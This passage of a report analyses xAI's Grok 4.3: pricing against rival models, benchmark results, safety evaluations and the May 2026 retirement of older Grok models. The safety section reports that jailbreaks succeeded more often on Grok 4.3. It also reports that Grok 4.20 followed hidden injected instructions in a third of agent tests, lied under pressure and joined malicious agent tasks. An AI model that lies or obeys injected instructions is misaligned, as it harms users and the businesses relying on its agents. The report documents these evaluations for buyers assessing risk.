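| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | $0.30 | $1.20 | $2.10 |

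The GPT-5.5 prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the Opus 4.7 prices from Anthropic, and the Gemini prices from Google. DeepSeek's full price comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). The prices for Haiku and the other Chinese models come from VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*.

Part of the price gap with OpenAI had opened only a week earlier, when OpenAI doubled both its input and output prices with GPT-5.5 in late April. GPT-5.4 had cost $2.50/$15, or $22.50 for the same job. OpenAI justified the increase by saying that the new model was more intelligent and needed far fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) largely supports the claim about tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, so the total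 cost of running the index rose by only about 20%.

Some Chinese models were cheaper than Grok 4.3 and others were more expensive. The job cost 23% less on Kimi K2.5 and 66% less on MiniMax M2.7, but 38% more on GLM-5.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more expensive than Grok 4.3 at full price but much cheaper at the discounted price developers were paying. DeepSeek took 75% off on 27 April, three days before Grok 4.3 reached developers, in an offer due to end on 5 May, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). By 7 May it had extended the offer to the end of the month, according to the price tracker *LLM API 公開価格*. DeepSeek didn't announce that the discounted price would be permanent until 22 May, so a developer choosing a model in the first week of May couldn't have counted on it lasting. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms*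 (2026) reported the permanent cut as an escalation of competition at home and abroad.

Grok 4.3's output was cheap relative to its input, so its price ranking depended on how much of each a job used. The product-description customer from the first section would have paid $6.25 on Grok 4.3, slightly less than on Gemini 3 Flash ($6.50) or Kimi K2.5 ($6.60). The contract customer would have paid $15 on either Grok 4.3 or Claude Haiku 4.5, but only $8 on Gemini 3 Flash.

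### Customers with a smaller saving

GPT-5.5 cost 12 times as much as Grok 4.3 for output, 4 times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for cached input. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists cached input at $0.50, compared with xAI's $0.20. Google also charged $0.20 for cached input with Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus an hourly fee for storage.

This matters most for agents. At the coding agents' mix of 90% cached input, 7% fresh input and 3% output, a million tokens cost $0.34 on Grok 4.3, half the $0.68 on Gemini 3.1 Pro before storage and a fifth of the $1.70 on GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $0.06, because its discounted price for cached input was less than half a cent per million tokens. An agent developer looking for the lowest price had a much stronger reason to choose DeepSeek over Grok than Grok over Gemini.

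The price gap also narrowed for long prompts. xAI doubled all its rates at 200,000 tokens, while OpenAI's surcharge began above 272,000 and raised the output price by only 50%. A 250,000-token prompt cost $0.63 on Grok 4.3 and $1.25 on GPT-5.5, making GPT-5.5 twice as expensive instead of four times.

OpenAI and Google offered bigger discounts than xAI to customers who could wait for their results, halving their prices for batch work. If xAI's 20% batch discount already applied in May, running the job in the table as a batch cost $5 on Grok 4.3, $9 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $22.50 on GPT-5.5.

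### The cost to run the Intelligence Index

The bills in this table are for version 4.0 of the index. The Decoder reported the bills for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort and for Opus 4.7. Chow reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's discounted bill in *DeepSeek V4 Pro tops global bang-for-buck ranking after 75% price cut*. The others come from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Score | Cost to run | Compared with Grok 4.3 |
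|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 60 | $3,959 | 10.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort | 57 | $4,811 | 12.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 57 | about $1,200 | 3.0 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | about $900 | 2.3 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | $948 | 2.4 times |
| **Grok 4.3** | 53 | **$395** | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full price | 52 | $1,071 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, discounted | 52 | $268 | 0.7 times |
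| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | $113 | 0.3 times |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 cost 7.2 and 6.4 times as much as Grok 4.3 for the three-to-one job, but 10 and 12 times as much on the index. A test suite with a lot of output could explain the figure for GPT-5.5, since its output price was 12 times Grok 4.3's. Opus 4.7's output price was only 10 times Grok 4.3's, so it must have used more tokens than Grok 4.3.

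Token counts from Artificial Analysis can be used to separate the two effects. In mid-April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 102 million output tokens for Opus 4.7, 57 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 121 million for GPT-5.4, which implies about 73 million for GPT-5.5. The next table shows what the same tokens would cost at Grok 4.3's rates, assuming that the rest of each bill, after output, was for input at the full rate.

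| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bill | $3,959 | $4,811 | $900 |
| Output tokens | 73 million | 102 million | 57 million |
| Implied input tokens | 356 million | 452 million | 108 million |
| Same tokens at Grok 4.3's prices | $627 | $820 | $278 |
| Gap due to price | 6.3 times | 5.9 times | 3.2 times |
| Gap due to token use | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 0.7 times |

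Price alone would have made the tests about six times as expensive on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as on Grok 4.3. That ratio is slightly lower than for the three-to-one job because the tests used more input per output token. The rest of the difference in their bills came from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 using more tokens than Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer tokens than Grok 4.3, so its bill was only 2.3 times as high.

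Much of the difference in token use was probably in input tokens. The 356 million input tokens estimated for GPT-5.5 would have cost $445 at Grok 4.3's price, more than Grok 4.3's whole bill. The most likely reason is that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 took more steps on the agent tests. Opus 4.7 also had a new tokenizer, which Anthropic said could produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. Anthropic kept the previous version's list price, so some customers were paying more for the same text.

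The gap also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at their highest settings for the headline comparison, but GPT-5.5 defaults to medium. At medium, it scored four points more than Grok 4.3 and cost three times as much. At low effort, it cost about $500, a quarter more than Grok 4.3.

These bills are approximate. Artificial Analysis first put Opus 4.7's bill at about $4,406, but the figure was $4,811 a week later. It also described GPT-5.5 as 30% cheaper to run than Opus 4.7, which implies a bill of about $3,370 rather than $3,959. In late May, Chow reported multiples that imply about $3,200 for GPT-5.5 and $5,100 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 probably cost 8 to 10 times as much to run as Grok 4.3, and Opus 4.7 probably cost 11 to 13 times as much.

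The bills probably also overstate the gap for customers who use caching. They still leave out discounts for cached input, an omission Artificial Analysis (2026) acknowledged in February. OpenAI's discount was 90% and xAI's was 84%, so counting them would have reduced GPT-5.5's input costs by more than Grok 4.3's.

### The Pareto frontier

Artificial Analysis described Grok 4.3 as "sitting comfortably on the Pareto frontier for intelligence versus cost". This means no model it had tested scored at least 53 for less than $395. The figures above are consistent with that, since every model that scored higher cost more than twice as much and every cheaper model scored lower.

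DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also on the frontier of score and cost in this group, so being on it doesn't make Grok 4.3 the best value. DeepSeek scored six points lower than Grok at less than a third of the cost. The frontier is more useful for ruling models out. Opus 4.7 at its highest effort was off it because Gemini got the same score for less than a fifth of the cost. A customer who needed a higher score than Grok's could get four more points from Gemini for about $500 more, while the next three points, from GPT-5.5, cost another $3,000.

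Grok 4.3 was on the frontier of score against cost with reasoning turned on, but probably well off it without reasoning. According to Dataconomy, the model without reasoning scored 31 on the index and generated 7.8 million output tokens, which would have cost about $20. DeepSeek V3.2, an older model, scored 42 for a total of $71. Grok 4.3 without reasoning would have cost more than that if it used more than about 41 million input tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used an estimated total of more than twice that many.

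The comparison also depends on the test. On GDPval-AA, the test of office work in which Grok 4.3 had improved most, it scored 1500 and MiniMax M2.7 scored 1514. That is nearly a tie, with MiniMax expected to win 52% of direct comparisons. But Artificial Analysis found that the two models used a similar number of tokens on the index as a whole, and MiniMax's prices were less than half of xAI's. For a customer interested only in this kind of work, MiniMax M2.7 was probably slightly better and much cheaper.

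A frontier based on token prices looks different from one based on the cost to run. On the day Grok 4.3 launched, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) plotted scores against token price and found that 9 of the 13 models on the frontier were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Kimi K2.6 was one of the nine, but it would not have been on a frontier based on cost to run, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored three points higher and cost slightly less.

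DeepSeek's discount cut V4 Pro's bill from $1,071 to $268, about a third less than Grok 4.3's, and V4 Pro scored only one point lower. With one more point, V4 Pro would have matched Grok 4.3's score at a lower cost, and Grok 4.3 would have fallen off the frontier. The launch claim was true, but by May it depended on a one-point difference that few customers would notice.

### Chinese and American prices

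VentureBeat called Grok 4.3's price "far closer to Chinese open source offerings than its U.S. proprietary rivals". It compared 17 models by the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. Grok 4.3 came to $3.75, between Kimi K2.5 at $3.60 and Z.ai's GLM-5 at $4.20. Google's flagship came to $14 and OpenAI's to $35.

The judgement is clearly right when Grok 4.3 is compared with the American flagships. It also holds for the three-to-one job, where the Chinese models in the first table cost between $2.10 and $8.70 and the American flagships between $18 and $45. But American companies also sold small models at prices similar to those of the Chinese models. On VentureBeat's measure, Gemini 3 Flash cost $3.50, which was closer to Grok 4.3's price than GLM-5's was, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $6. Like the Chinese companies, xAI charged about as much for its best model as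 Google and Anthropic did for their small ones.

VentureBeat's method slightly favors Grok 4.3 because it adds the two prices, which gives output as much weight as input. Grok's output price was the more competitive of the two, with four of the other 16 models charging less for output and ten charging less for input. VentureBeat also listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at its full price, although the discount had begun four days earlier. With DeepSeek's discount included, Grok 4.3 ranks ninth of the 17 models for the three-to-one job.

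Grok 4.3 cost less to run than the leading Chinese models at their full prices. GLM-5.1 cost $544, and Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about twice that. Artificial Analysis attributed V4 Pro's high cost partly to the 190 million output tokens it generated on the tests. V4 Pro became cheaper to run than Grok 4.3 only after DeepSeek cut its price by 75%.

Grok 4.3 and V4 Pro were similarly priced, but they also differed in who could sell them. V4 Pro's licence lets other companies host the model, and Artificial Analysis expected many to do so, which would let customers switch to another host if DeepSeek raised its price. Grok 4.3's weights were not public, so customers could buy it only from xAI and the companies xAI chose to supply.

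## What Grok 4.3 could do, and how safe it was

Grok 4.3 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, seven points below GPT-5.5 and four below Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It matched or beat more expensive models on questions about legal and financial documents, but fell behind them on coding, difficult mathematics and long unsupervised tasks. Microsoft, which sells Grok 4.3 through its Azure cloud service, found it less safe than the other models it sells that way.

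### Progress since Grok 4.20

The table compares Grok 4.3 with the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis published the first four results. The rest come from the 2026 pages *CaseLaw*, *CorpFin*, *Grok 4.3* and *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* by Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, except for Grok 4.20's CaseLaw score, which is based on a 25-point gain that VentureBeat reported.

| Test | What the model does | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.3 |
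|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests, including coding and science | 49 | 53 |
| GDPval-AA | Produces office documents | 1179 | 1500 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Handles simulated customer support for a phone company | 93% | 98% |
| IFBench | Follows precise instructions | 81% | 81% |
| CaseLaw v2 | Answers questions about Canadian court cases | about 54% | 79.3% |
| CorpFin v2 | Answers questions about long credit agreements | 63.7% | 68.5% |
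| LegalBench | Solves legal reasoning problems | 77.7% | 84.5% |
| Vals Index | Vals AI's combined score | 47.7% | 48.3% |

The upgrade to Grok 4.3 raised the combined score on the Intelligence Index by four points, but on the Vals Index by less than one. Grok 4.3 also took about nine minutes per test on the Vals Index, compared with under two and a half for Grok 4.20. How much a customer gained from switching therefore depended heavily on the type of work.

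Both firms' headline results are for high reasoning effort. The default on Amazon Bedrock is low, according to Amazon's documentation, so customers who don't change the setting will probably get somewhat weaker results.

Grok 4.3 improved most on GDPval-AA, which turns an AI judge's verdicts into Elo scores. In this rating system from chess, the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. Grok 4.3 was 276 points behind GPT-5.5, so its expected win rate was:

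1 ÷ (1 + 10^(276/400)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4.90) = 0.17, or 17%

By the same formula, Grok 4.3's 321-point gain over Grok 4.20 means it should win 86% of comparisons between the two. It also overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test, though it scored lower on the overall index.

Grok 4.3 did worse against GPT-5.5 on the next version of the test, GDPval-AA v2. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives scores of 1085 for Grok 4.3 and 1493 for GPT-5.5. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but the gap between the models had grown to 408 points, which implies that Grok 4.3 would win about 9% of the time.

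Grok 4.3 scored 98% on τ²-Bench Telecom, the same as Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The test had become too easy to show how well strong models would handle harder support work. A later test from the same family covers banking, and a model must follow the bank's rules and leave its database in the correct state. GPT-5.5 scored 31% on it, and the best score SpaceXAI listed was 33%.

Grok 4.3 answered more factual questions correctly than Grok 4.20 but was also more likely to guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Grok 4.3's accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, was eight points higher than Grok 4.20's. Its non-hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions on which it avoided giving a wrong answer, was eight points lower.

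Suppose a model gets 30 out of 100 questions right, gets 14 wrong and declines 56. Its non-hallucination rate is 56 out of 70, or 80%. If its accuracy rises to 38% and its non-hallucination rate falls to 72%, it will decline about 45 questions and get about 17 wrong. Eight more correct answers for three more wrong ones is a good trade for someone who checks the answers, but perhaps a bad one for a company that sends them straight to its customers.

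Grok 4.3 still had a lower hallucination rate than most rivals. Only Grok 4.20 was clearly better, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was about level. Amazon advertises Grok 4.3's "low hallucination rate". That is fair compared with other companies' models, but customers moving from Grok 4.20 would have seen the rate rise.

### Law and finance

Grok 4.3 ranked first on CaseLaw v2, nearly six points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In this test, models read recent Canadian court decisions and answer questions about them, such as which is the best precedent for a given situation. Vals AI keeps the questions private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. But the held-out set has only 104 questions, so if the published scores are based on it, the lead is about six questions.

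VentureBeat suggested that Grok 4.3 improved at legal work because it always reasons. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Grok 4.20 version on Vals AI's site also reasoned. The improvement seems real, since Grok 4.3 also gained almost seven points on LegalBench. But it ranks only 32nd of 151 models on that benchmark, so its first place on CaseLaw doesn't show that it was the best model for legal work in general.

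Grok 4.3's lead on CorpFin was much smaller. This test uses credit agreements, the contracts for large corporate loans, which often run to more than 200 pages. Some questions require a simple fact, such as the name of the borrower's lawyers, and others a calculation from several clauses. Grok 4.3 scored 68.53% and GPT-5.5 scored 68.42%. Vals AI asks 858 questions three times each, with a different selection of pages each time, so the difference is about three answers in 2,574.

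A tie with GPT-5.5 was still a good result for a cheap model. Each question used about 80,000 tokens. If nearly all of those were input, a question cost about 10 cents on Grok 4.3 and 40 cents on GPT-5.5. But xAI already had a cheaper model, Grok 4.1 Fast, that was almost as good at this work. It scored 66.0% and cost less than 2 cents per question.

Musk announced that Grok 4.3 was the smartest AI in the world for legal analysis and financial contracts, according to Kalak's *Musk claims Grok 4.3 is “smartest AI” in benchmark tests*. The two first places support a narrower claim, and by August Grok 4.3 had fallen to eighth on CorpFin, the finance test. Vals AI has since retired both tests as saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish well between strong models. It had already replaced CorpFin with a spreadsheet test in May for that reason, according to *Investing in Vals*, an article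 by a16z, which is an investor in the company.

Amazon recommends Grok 4.3 for reviewing contracts, researching case law and analysing credit agreements, uses that closely match the tests it did best on. A law firm would have had good reason to try it, although even the best score on CaseLaw meant that about one answer in five was wrong.

### Coding, mathematics and long tasks

According to VentureBeat, Vals AI found that Grok 4.3 had improved at some kinds of coding but was still weak at coding in general. The model also struggled with hard mathematics, scoring 11% on ProofBench, and The Decoder put it in 13th place.

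ProofBench has 100 private problems at about the level of a graduate course. Epoch AI's *ProofBench*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that models get up to 40 turns per problem and can search a library of existing mathematics. They must write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof either passes or fails, so Grok 4.3's score means it solved about 11 problems. Vals AI's *ProofBench* explains that the test is this strict because solutions in ordinary language can hide small errors that take people a long time to find. A model might understand a problem but fail to write the proof in Lean, so the score probably matters more to customers who need reliable proofs than to those who need everyday calculations.

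Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run shops, found a different weakness with Vending-Bench 2, a test that puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, handles refunds and pays daily fees. The model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000.

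Andon Labs called Grok 4.3 a "big regression" on this test and joked that it had "narcolepsy problems", because it tended to sleep for days at a time instead of running the business. VentureBeat speculated that constant reasoning might have made the model too cautious to act, but had no test results to support this.

Grok 4.3 seems to have been much better at tasks with a clear end than at running a business, where an agent has to keep noticing that there is work to do. That would explain its large gain on GDPval-AA, which also tests agents, but on tasks that end when a document is finished. Low token prices don't help with running a business, since an agent that does nothing uses few tokens anyway and the business still loses sales.

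### Microsoft's safety evaluation

Microsoft sells Grok 4.3 as one of its "Direct from Azure" models, a selected group that it hosts and supports itself. On its page for the model, Microsoft warns that its evaluations found Grok 4.3 "to be less safe than other models" in that group. The model was more likely to produce harmful content, including hateful, sexual and violent material and content that glorifies self-harm. Microsoft also says that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeeded significantly more often on Grok 4.3 than on other models.

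Retailers rarely give this kind of warning about something they sell. Microsoft had a commercial reason to play the problem down, which makes its finding more credible. The comparison covers only models that Microsoft evaluated and sells directly, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.3 was less safe than every other model on the market.

Microsoft requires customers to include safety instructions in the system message, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, and to use Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service. It warns that these measures "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and that the model may produce kinds of harmful content the filter doesn't cover. It therefore advises customers to test the model for their own purposes, and add any further protection they need, before using it in a live product.

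Amazon's documentation for the same model has no such warning, but it doesn't report any safety tests either, so the lack of a warning is not evidence against Microsoft's finding.

### xAI's own safety tests

Microsoft refers customers to xAI's model card for details of how xAI evaluates Grok 4.3 and limits its risks. A model card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety. xAI has not always published one at launch. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August.

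xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came out about three weeks before Grok 4.3 reached developers. Its results are for the older model and may not apply to the new one, but they show what xAI tests and where its previous flagship was weak.

| Test of Grok 4.20 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a chat | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 1% |
| Openly malicious tasks given to an agent (AgentHarm) | 30% |
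| Malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads (AgentDojo) | 33% |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 27% |

In xAI's chat tests, Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests. The tests used several thousand requests in six languages, and another model judged the replies. Grok 4.20 was much less safe as an agent, going along with 30% of undisguised harmful tasks such as fraud and harassment. It also followed hidden instructions a third of the time, a serious risk for a business whose agent reads emails from strangers.

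xAI's low jailbreak rate is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding. Grok 4.3 may have been easier to jailbreak than Grok 4.20. The methods may also have differed: xAI used its own collection of jailbreak templates, each limited to a single message, and a model that resists those could still give in to other attacks. xAI also relies partly on filters outside the model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject requests about subjects such as biological weapons and self-harm, and a test of the model without them would probably find more failures.

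When the system message encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of xAI's test scenarios, up from 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI said the rate rose because the model had become better at following system messages. If Grok 4.3 is similar, the safety instructions that Microsoft requires may work fairly well, but a malicious customer could also use the system message to make the model more dangerous.

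None of this evidence shows that Grok 4.3's low price caused its safety problems. Microsoft doesn't give a cause or compare models by price, and xAI's own figures don't show safety consistently getting worse as prices fell. Grok 4.20 was much cheaper than Grok 4, yet it lied less often on the MASK test (27% against 43%) and was less likely to encourage users' delusions, though it was more vulnerable to harmful system messages. xAI may have spent too little on safety to keep its prices down, or it may have chosen to restrict its models less than other companies do. We would need information about xAI's safety spending and decisions to know which explanation is right.

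### What checking adds to the bill

A model that makes more mistakes or needs more supervision costs more than its token prices suggest. Suppose a job uses 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which cost 1.75 cents on Grok 4.3 and 11 cents on GPT-5.5. The customer checks every result and runs the job again if it is wrong. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the check catches every error, the average cost of a correct result is:

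(cost of one attempt + cost of one check) ÷ chance of success

The table uses hypothetical success rates of 80% for Grok 4.3 and 90% for GPT-5.5.

| Cost of each check | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.5 | Saving with Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (automatic) | 3.4 cents | 13.3 cents | 74% |
| 50 cents (one minute of a person's time at $30 an hour) | 64.7 cents | 67.8 cents | 5% |

With an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works, Grok 4.3 remains far cheaper despite its extra failures. When a person does the checking, their time makes up most of the cost and the saving nearly disappears. If Grok 4.3's success rate were below about 76%, it would be the more expensive model. Retries may also help less than the formula assumes, because a model that gets something wrong once will often get it wrong again.

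Safety measures add to the cost of every request. The customer-support reply from earlier, with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, costs 0.2 cents on Grok 4.3 without reasoning. A 500-token safety instruction adds 31% to that at the full input price, or 5% if it is cached. If a filtering service charges 0.05 cents per text, screening both the message and the reply adds another 50% of the original cost. With both measures and no caching, the reply costs about 0.36 cents. That is still much cheaper than GPT-5.5, where the reply would cost 1.4 cents with no protection. Many businesses would also filter GPT-5.5's replies, which would widen the gap.

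A filter could save money for customers who buy directly from xAI, because xAI charges 5 cents for some requests that its own filters block. At 0.05 cents per message, screening messages before sending them to xAI would pay for itself if it caught at least one such request in every hundred messages.

The testing Microsoft recommends is a larger expense for small customers. If it cost $5,000, a business saving about one cent per reply would need to send nearly half a million replies to earn the money back.

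## The withdrawal of xAI's cheapest models in May 2026

At noon Pacific time on 15 May 2026, two weeks after Grok 4.3 reached developers, xAI retired eight older models, including its cheap Fast models. The old model names still worked, but xAI redirected most text requests to Grok 4.3 and charged for them at Grok 4.3's prices. This made the same work much more expensive for customers of the Fast models and much cheaper for customers of Grok 4, which was also retired.

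### Where the requests went

Developers select a model by naming it in each request. When a company retires a model, requests that use the old name often fail, and the developer has to choose a replacement. xAI instead redirected the old names, according to its customer guide, *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*.

| Retired model | Where requests went |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 Fast, reasoning versions | Grok 4.3, low effort |
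| Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning versions | Grok 4.3, no reasoning |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4.3, low effort |
| Grok 3 | Grok 4.3, no reasoning |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok Build 0.1, a newer coding model |
| Grok Imagine Image Pro | Grok Imagine Image Quality, another image generator |

xAI gave customers less than ten days' notice. It emailed them on the night of 5 May, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). The email said that requests to the retired models "will no longer work", which contradicted the guide. Model Radar, in *Your LLM provider will deprecate your model*, pointed out that customers could therefore expect either errors or a different model at a different price, depending on which they read. The guide was correct, and requests went to a different model.

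Customers who bought the models through other companies lost access at different times. LLM Gateway's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* lists that model as deactivated since 15 May. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot coding tool a week's notice of the model's removal and attributed the early date to xAI's decision. It suggested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as replacements, but no Grok model. Oracle's cloud customers could keep using Grok 4 until 15 August, according to the company's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*.

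### Three customers' bills

A customer who uses three million input tokens and one million output tokens a month pays $6.25 on Grok 4.3 (3 × $1.25 + $2.50).

| Customer's old model | Old bill | Bill on Grok 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 × $0.20 + $0.50 = **$1.10** | **$6.25** | 5.7 times as high |
| Grok 4 | 3 × $3 + $15 = **$24.00** | **$6.25** | 74% lower |
| Grok 4.20, at its launch price | 3 × $2 + $6 = **$12.00** | **$6.25** | 48% lower |

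The first two customers had no choice about switching, but the third switched voluntarily, since xAI didn't retire Grok 4.20. Grok 3 had the same list price as Grok 4, so its customers also saved 74% if they used the same number of tokens.

Token use probably changed for some customers. Low effort may have shortened the reasoning, and so reduced the output, for those who had used the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. That couldn't have cancelled the increase, because the input alone cost $3.75 on Grok 4.3, more than three times the entire old bill.

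The increase was slightly larger for customers who sent a lot of text and needed very short answers. For a company that sorts a million support emails a month, with 1,000 input tokens and 10 output tokens for each, the monthly bill would have risen from $205 to $1,275. The increase was smaller for agents that reread a lot of cached text, because the cached price quadrupled, from $0.05 to $0.20. At the coding agents' mix, which is 90% cached input, the price of a million tokens rose from about 7 cents to 34 cents.

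Long prompts are a partial exception. Grok 4.1 Fast's input and output prices doubled above 128,000 tokens, while Grok 4.3's don't rise until 200,000. The input cost of a 150,000-token prompt therefore only about tripled, from 6 cents to 19 cents. Prompts of more than a million tokens fit in the Fast models' context window but were too long for Grok 4.3.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's guide is inconsistent about Grok Code Fast 1, the company's cheap model for coding agents. The notice at the top says that requests to all the retired text models will go to Grok 4.3. The table further down sends Grok Code Fast 1 to Grok Build 0.1 instead. A developer critique by FlareCanary, in *xAI retired 8 Grok models on May 15*, agrees with the notice and warns that coding customers would pay Grok 4.3's prices.

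The table is more likely to be right, because it covers each model individually and the guide's advice on coding matches the table. *Meet Grok Build 0.1 The Model That Codes Like an Agent*, a blog post by the reseller AI/ML API, also lists the old name as an alias for Grok Build 0.1. xAI left both the notice and the table entry in place when it updated the guide in September.

The timing may explain the confusion. Grok Build 0.1 entered early access on 19 May, according to SpaceXSI's release notes, four days after xAI retired the older model. Requests might have gone to Grok 4.3 in those four days.

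Grok Build 0.1 cost $1/$2 when it entered public beta on 29 May. xAI's *Grok Build 0.1 on API* (2026) describes it as the company's fastest coding model and as an economical choice for other agent work. It was still much more expensive than Grok Code Fast 1, which had cost $0.20/$1.50:

| Work | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok Build 0.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million input and 1 million output tokens | $2.10 | $5.00 | $6.25 |
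| 1 million tokens at the coding agents' mix | $0.08 | $0.31 | $0.34 |

A coding agent's costs roughly quadrupled, mainly because the price of cached input rose from $0.02 to $0.20. Grok 4.3 also charged $0.20 for cached input, so the choice between the two models made little difference to an agent's costs.

### The developers' complaints

FlareCanary's main objection was that the change caused no errors. A request that worked on 14 May still worked on 16 May, so error-monitoring software would not have detected the change. Many companies also estimate their costs by multiplying their token use by a stored price for the model they requested. The first customer's dashboard would still have shown $1.10 while xAI charged $6.25. FlareCanary sells a service that monitors for such changes, so it had an interest in making the problem sound serious, but its description of the mechanism matches xAI's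 guide.

Its claim that the invoice would be the first sign of the change is too strong. xAI had emailed its customers, and since 30 April every response from its API had included the exact cost of the request. A company that recorded that figure could have spotted the increase within minutes. But the feature was two weeks old when the redirects began, and software written before it was introduced would have ignored it.

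FlareCanary also objected to the loss of cheap backups. Some developers had set up their software to switch to Grok 4 Fast if Grok 4.3 was overloaded or unavailable. After 15 May both names led to Grok 4.3, so costs would have stayed at the usual Grok 4.3 level when the backup took over, rather than jumping as FlareCanary warned. The loss of a separate model was probably more serious, since a fault in Grok 4.3 could now stop the backup as well.

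The complaint about reasoning is harder to assess. Customers who had picked a reasoning model for difficult work now got low reasoning effort unless they changed the setting. FlareCanary said the answers would be measurably worse on hard cases but gave no measurements. Grok 4.3 was newer and generally stronger, so even at low effort it might still have beaten Grok 4 Fast on many tasks. Customers could raise the effort but would pay for the extra tokens. If the extra reasoning doubled the output in the three-to-one job, the bill would rise from $6.25 to $8.75.

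The change also disrupted testing. Developers often check a new prompt by comparing its results with earlier results from the same model. If the old model name now pointed to Grok 4.3, a difference in the results could come from the prompt, the model or both.

Some customers were angrier about the short notice. Willison quotes a developer from SpeechMap, a project that studies what AI models will and won't write about, who had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast. The model had been on the API for less than six months. The developer complained that xAI offered no fast, cheap alternative, and promised never to depend on the company's products again. One developer's anger doesn't show how many customers left, but the complaint about alternatives was justified. Even Grok Build 0.1 would have cost $5 for the job that cost $1.10 on Grok 4.1 Fast.

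### xAI's case

xAI said it was retiring the models to concentrate on its newest generation. Willison wondered whether they had been running in Colossus 1, the data centre whose capacity xAI agreed to lease to Anthropic in a deal announced the day after the email. He had only the timing to go on.

The redirects helped customers by keeping an application running even if its owner missed the email. xAI also stated the new prices plainly in its guide, and recommended choosing a replacement for each use before 15 May "to avoid unexpected cost increases". OpenAI, too, gave short notice for its February retirements, about two weeks according to Model Radar.

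xAI's case was strong for customers of Grok 3 and Grok 4, who got a newer model at a much lower price. It was weaker for customers of the Fast models. The guide recommended that those who didn't need reasoning move to Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off, but the redirect would have sent them there anyway, so following the advice let them plan for the higher price but not avoid it.

Not every customer needed Grok 4.3's extra ability, since Grok 4.1 Fast had been almost as good at answering questions about credit agreements. Customers who wanted to keep their costs down had better options from other companies. MiniMax M2.7 and the discounted DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about twice as much as Grok 4.1 Fast for the three-to-one job, but only a third as much as Grok 4.3.

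### When Grok 4.20 became cheaper

xAI lowered Grok 4.20's price from $2/$6 to $1.25/$2.50 between 24 April and 20 May 2026. Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* gives the old price in an assessment from the first of those dates, and LLM Reference's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning on xAI Console* gives the new one in a listing refreshed on the second. ChangeRadar's *xAI · Grok* found the new price on a version of xAI's own price page dated 27 May.

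The cut may have come in the last few days of that period. CostBench's *xAI Grok API Price History* recorded prices from $0.20 to $30 on xAI's page on 17 May, so the page probably still listed the retired models two days after their withdrawal. By 23 May the range was $1.25 to $2.50. If xAI cut Grok 4.20's price in the same revision, the cut came between 17 and 20 May, but it could have come earlier.

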